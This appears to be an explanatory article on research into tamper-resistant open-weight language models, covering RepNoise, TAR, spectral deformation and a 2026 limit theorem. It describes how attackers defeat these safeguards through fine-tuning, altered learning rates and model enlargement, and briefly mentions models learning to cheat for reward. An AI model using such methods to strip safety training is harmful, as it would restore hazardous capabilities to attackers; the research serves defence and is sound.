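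The most serious practical limit is that the defender has to anticipate the attacker's data. When the team defended a model with BeaverTails and attacked it with 100 questions from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, harmfulness rose to 0.74. The same attack with BeaverTails questions reached only 0.06. Adding other HEx-PHI questions to the defence reduced the HEx-PHI score to 0.01. A defence built with BeaverTails also failed against training on toxic text, and made the weakest such attack more effective than on the undefended model (0.63 against 0.40). RepNoise therefore does not meet the harder form of the generalization condition. Rosati and colleagues wrote that real defenders are unlikely to have data so close to the attacker's.

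Rosati and colleagues were open about these failures. In the original title of their May 2024 preprint, they claimed that representation noising "effectively prevents" harmful fine-tuning. In the NeurIPS title, they called it only a defence mechanism, and in their slides they added the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" to the main results.

### Rosati's views on policy

Rosati described TTDA as one part of AI safety, not a general solution. He thought it would be most useful against nearer-term risks, such as help with weapons development, illegal content on a massive scale, and fraud. Someone still has to decide which domains to forbid, and Rosati considered this a fundamental alignment problem. He hoped people could agree more easily on a few domains, such as weapons and fraud. Rosati and colleagues warned that any definition of harm might protect some groups at the expense of others.

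He was already thinking about certification when he planned the AI Safety Camp project. *Asymmetric control in LLMs* mentions that developers might one day certify their models as "inoculated". In 2024 he also hoped for proofs of how hard a model is to retrain and for ways to certify independently that a released model has a defence. He suggested that this could lead to rules requiring companies to include such defences in models above a certain level of capability before releasing them or selling access to fine-tuning.

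These rules would not stop an organisation that can train its own model from scratch, and Rosati would leave that problem to controls on computing power. They would also achieve little if other developers kept releasing equally capable models without safety training. Rosati's work assumes that such releases will stop, though he admitted this may be too strong. Certification would also need a better defence than RepNoise, which a higher learning rate defeated. An inspector could have certified a RepNoise model only against attacks that someone had already tried.

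## How the defences held up, and the 2026 result on their limits

In a LessWrong discussion in 2024, a commenter asked Rosati what attack budget he had in mind. RepNoise's tests had used a single pass through 10,000 examples, which the commenter called tiny compared with the cost of training a model. The commenter said that open-source developers trying to remove a model's safety training might spend $1 million or more, and that China or a large terrorist group might spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training a model from scratch. The commenter had thought about how to stop attackers with that much money and saw no promising way.

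Rosati conceded the point. He had no particular budget in mind, and he called the attacks in the paper "baby" sized. The largest of the main attacks had cost at most $1.40, and the commenter's lower figure was about 700,000 times that. But he still thought defences were worth building against everyone who couldn't afford to train a model from scratch. He suggested they would matter more if models came to cost billions of dollars and governments could trace who was training one. A defence would then be very valuable if breaking it cost nearly as much as training a new model.

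### Later tests

The defences of 2024 did not come close to that. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented TAR, a rival to RepNoise that trains a model against simulated attacks. They described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they had considered. Later that year Qi, Henderson and colleagues, who had shown that ten examples could undo safety training, found that small changes to an attack, even a different random seed, could defeat RepNoise and TAR. Other researchers have since concluded that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, will consistently undo the existing techniques.

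In a 2024 paper on reverse preference attacks, Rosati and his co-authors tested defences against attackers who use reinforcement learning to reward a model for harmful answers. Defences worked well if the defender controlled the training, as a company selling access to fine-tuning does. Defences stored only in the model's weights, the only kind an open-weight model can have, did worse. A 2025 study of model tampering by Che, Casper and colleagues, including Rosati, found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

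### Why curvature slows training

By 2026, researchers had many defences but no general account of why they worked or failed. Rosati and colleagues proposed one in their February 2026 paper. They treated every defence as an attempt to control the convergence rate, meaning how many training steps an attacker needs to reach a given result.

Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and a higher learning rate makes the step longer. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots.

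An invented model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose that its loss is

½(c × x² + y²)

so that training should bring both weights to zero. The number c is the curvature in the x direction. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies x by (1 − ηc) and y by (1 − η). If c is 1, a learning rate of 1 brings both weights to zero in a single step. If c is 10,000, any rate above 0.0002 makes x larger with every step, and training diverges. At a safe rate of 0.0001, x still reaches zero at once, but y loses only a ten-thousandth of its value per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The one steep direction has slowed progress in the other.

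A language model has billions of weights, and mathematicians collect the curvatures for all of them in a matrix called the Hessian. Its largest singular value (roughly, the curvature in the steepest direction) sets a minimum for a quantity L, and the best learning rate for ordinary gradient descent is 1/L. For the fastest possible method that uses only slopes, the number of steps k needed to guarantee a result is

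k ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the target and ε is the error the attacker will accept. If L becomes 10,000 times larger, the steps become 10,000 times smaller. The attacker then needs about 100 times as many, because 100 is the square root of 10,000. An attack that took 50 steps would take about 5,000. This is the best case for the attacker and assumes a bowl-shaped loss. In the worst case that Rosati and colleagues give, the number of steps grows with the square of L, so it would be 100 million times larger.

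Another defence that follows from the formula is to increase d by moving the released weights far from any harmful ones. Rosati and colleagues rejected this because a pretrained model usually starts close to whatever fine-tuning is meant to achieve. Their own 2024 attempt, which trained a model to be bad at harmful answers, had not worked well either. They also considered trapping the model at a point where every small change makes the loss worse. Such points are rare in large networks and extremely hard to find, and some training methods can escape them, so curvature was the remaining option.

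### How SpecDef raises it

An attack of five thousand steps still takes little compute, so spectral deformation (SpecDef) is meant to do more than slow training. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one millionth, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature is high enough to make training diverge at every larger rate, the attacker has no usable rate left.

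The difficulty is raising the curvature without changing what the model does. A layer with a single weight of 3 turns an input of 1 into an output of 3. If that weight is replaced with two weights applied one after the other, 30,000 and 0.0001, the output is still 3. But adding 0.0001 to the second weight doubles the output to 6, whereas adding 0.0001 to the original weight would raise the output only to 3.0001. The new model gives the same answers but is far more sensitive to training.

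In a real layer, the weights form a matrix that stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a chosen number, α, and adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. In the main language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues did this to the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The procedure runs once, before release, and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

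The mathematical support is a theorem that links the weights to the Hessian. Part of the Hessian has the form of a product of matrices, A × B × C, where B is one of the model's weight matrices. The theorem states that

largest singular value of the Hessian ≥ a × b × c × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here b is the largest singular value of B, a and c are singular values of A and C, and the two cosines measure how well the matrices are aligned. Raising b raises the minimum curvature in proportion, as long as the other factors aren't close to zero. If the matrices are poorly aligned, the defender may have to change more layers or more singular values. This is an advance on RepNoise, whose theorem only gave a reason to try the method.

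Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues had presented an earlier version, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, at a 2025 workshop on AI governance. They described the method as a global lock that makes training on any task too slow and unstable to succeed.

### The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B

For the main comparison, Rosati and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in versions that earlier methods had altered to remove or protect knowledge useful for biological weapons. They retrained each version on that subject at five learning rates, and counted an attack as successful when the model scored above 60% on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach that score for some of the methods. ELM is a method for erasing knowledge, and the SpecDef model is the ELM model with SpecDef added (α =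 10,000).

| Method | Score before attack | Lowest rate | Second-lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached (46.8% after 510 steps) | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7% after 510 steps) | 126 | 66 |
| SpecDef | 20.4% | Model collapsed | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |

RepNoise and TAR appeared to work at the lowest learning rate, but at the next rate up, RepNoise delayed the attacker by only ten steps compared with no defence. None of the ten earlier methods compared resisted the attack at every learning rate tested. Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise and TAR also failed to do so against harmful fine-tuning, which Rosati had built RepNoise to defend against.

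SpecDef's result has to be read differently because the paper counts a collapsed model as a successful defence. A model counts as collapsed if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. With SpecDef, this happened within about ten steps at every learning rate. Counting collapse as a success is reasonable, because a broken model is no use to an attacker. But the attacker has lost only one copy and a few minutes, and can download the model again and try something else.

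The multiplier also has to be large enough, and how large depends on the attack. When Rosati and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on the harmful answers in BeaverTails at the lowest rate, the unprotected model took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness of 0.62. With α at 10,000, the setting that had worked for biology, average harmfulness reached 0.62 after 13 steps, though at least one of the three runs had collapsed. α had to be 1 million before every run collapsed at every rate. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B took 580 steps to retrain at the lowest rate without SpecDef and 16 with α at 1,000, and it collapsed reliably at 10,000.

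A SpecDef model with too small a multiplier can be easier to retrain than one with no protection. According to the paper, higher curvature also produces larger gradients, which speed up training until it diverges, and the method is not meant for small multipliers. Developers would have to test each model carefully before release, and a mistake could leave users worse off than having no defence.

Rosati and colleagues also tried three training methods that might have overcome SpecDef because they take curvature into account. These methods undid the earlier defences very easily, but none overcame SpecDef at high multipliers. In a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, a version altered to produce less nudity still produced 59 instances across 205 images. After retraining, the count was 311 without further protection, about 128 with an earlier defence called IMMA, and 0 with SpecDef.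 Since 0 is lower than the original 59, the SpecDef-protected model had probably stopped producing recognisable pictures after retraining.

SpecDef has almost no downside for anyone who only runs the model. Scores on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one point, even with α at 1 billion, and some rose slightly. RepNoise made its model refuse more harmless questions, but SpecDef should not have this effect because it leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

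SpecDef blocks all training, harmless or harmful, so it fails the trainability condition that Rosati and colleagues set in 2024. It also falls short of TTDA's original aim, which was to block training only in chosen domains. A dental clinic, for example, could run the model but could not train it to answer like the receptionist. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later versions might tie the effect to particular kinds of data. Some developers may want a complete lock anyway. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, which Apple published, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues start from the view that concerns about unauthorized changes sometimes outweigh the benefits of letting users modify a model.

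### The limit theorem

The second half of the February 2026 paper considers an attacker who understands the defence. Rosati and colleagues first prove that, under standard assumptions about the network and its data, a defender who wants to raise curvature without limit while preserving the model's behaviour must do so by changing the weight matrices. They then prove that an informed attacker can reverse any such change and restore fast training. The attacker has to make the model larger, but the overhead grows only linearly with the added size.

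Raising SpecDef's multiplier, α, adds little protection relative to the size of the increase. Rosati's team applied SpecDef to all the layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, then attacked it. With α at 100,000, the attacker needed a model about 4 times the size of the protected one. At 1 million this rose to about 6 times, and at 10 million to about 10 times. A hundredfold increase in α therefore made the attacker's model only two and a half times as large. Memory use rose from 1.63 gigabytes to as much as 9.30, which many gaming computers can supply, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 seconds to 7.5.

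A tenfold increase would be very expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Nobody has yet measured it, because the team's computing budget only allowed them to test the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with a single protected layer. In that test, the attack recovered the biology knowledge within 130 steps at every multiplier they tried.

Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish between a safety regime and a security regime. In the safety regime, there is no adversary, but someone may remove safety training by accident, as can happen when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data, or a model may learn to cheat because cheating earns a reward in training. In the security regime, adversaries with varying levels of skill and money deliberately try to break the defence. They recommend controlling convergence only for the safety regime. It might deter adversaries with little skill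 or computing power, but not a state that wanted help with weapons.

The distinction is sound, but SpecDef does not fit the safety regime very well either. People who remove safety training by accident are mostly trying to fine-tune a model for ordinary work, and SpecDef prevents the accident by making that fine-tuning impossible. It would be much more useful in this regime if the team could limit its effect to harmful data.

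Rosati and colleagues suggest looking for security outside training. One option is hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that it is running approved software. Another is functional encryption, which lets a user obtain a permitted result from encrypted data without seeing the rest. Both would change what an open release means, because users could no longer run and alter the weights freely.

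Rosati and colleagues submitted the paper to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but it is unclear whether the conference accepted it. The Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, where Majumdar works, lists it as a working paper. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a direct reply.

### Filtering and wider testing

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the data a model first learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. The February 2026 comparison was less favourable. The strongly filtered model began at 40.8% on the biology test and reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at the second-highest learning rate, but it passed 60% after 126 steps at the highest rate. That was still the slowest recovery at that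 rate among models that did not collapse. The filtered model's result is not strictly comparable with the Llama results, because filtering requires training a separate model from the start.

The limit theorem also fits filtering least well. Rosati and colleagues write that it applies to any defence that works by making harmful training take longer. But their proof is about curvature, and they dismissed distance on the grounds that a pretrained model is already close to what the attacker wants. This is less obviously true of a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which lowering the curvature would not do. However, filtering does not protect refusals, and a user can still put the missing information into the prompt.

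The failures at untested learning rates also suggest that defences need common tests. TamperBench, a 2026 benchmark, applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and searches for effective training settings for each pair of model and attack.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues returned to the idea behind RepNoise, that a model is hard to retrain once the harmful information is gone. They concluded in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing the information does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering. There were already signs of this in the 2024 experiments with RepNoise.
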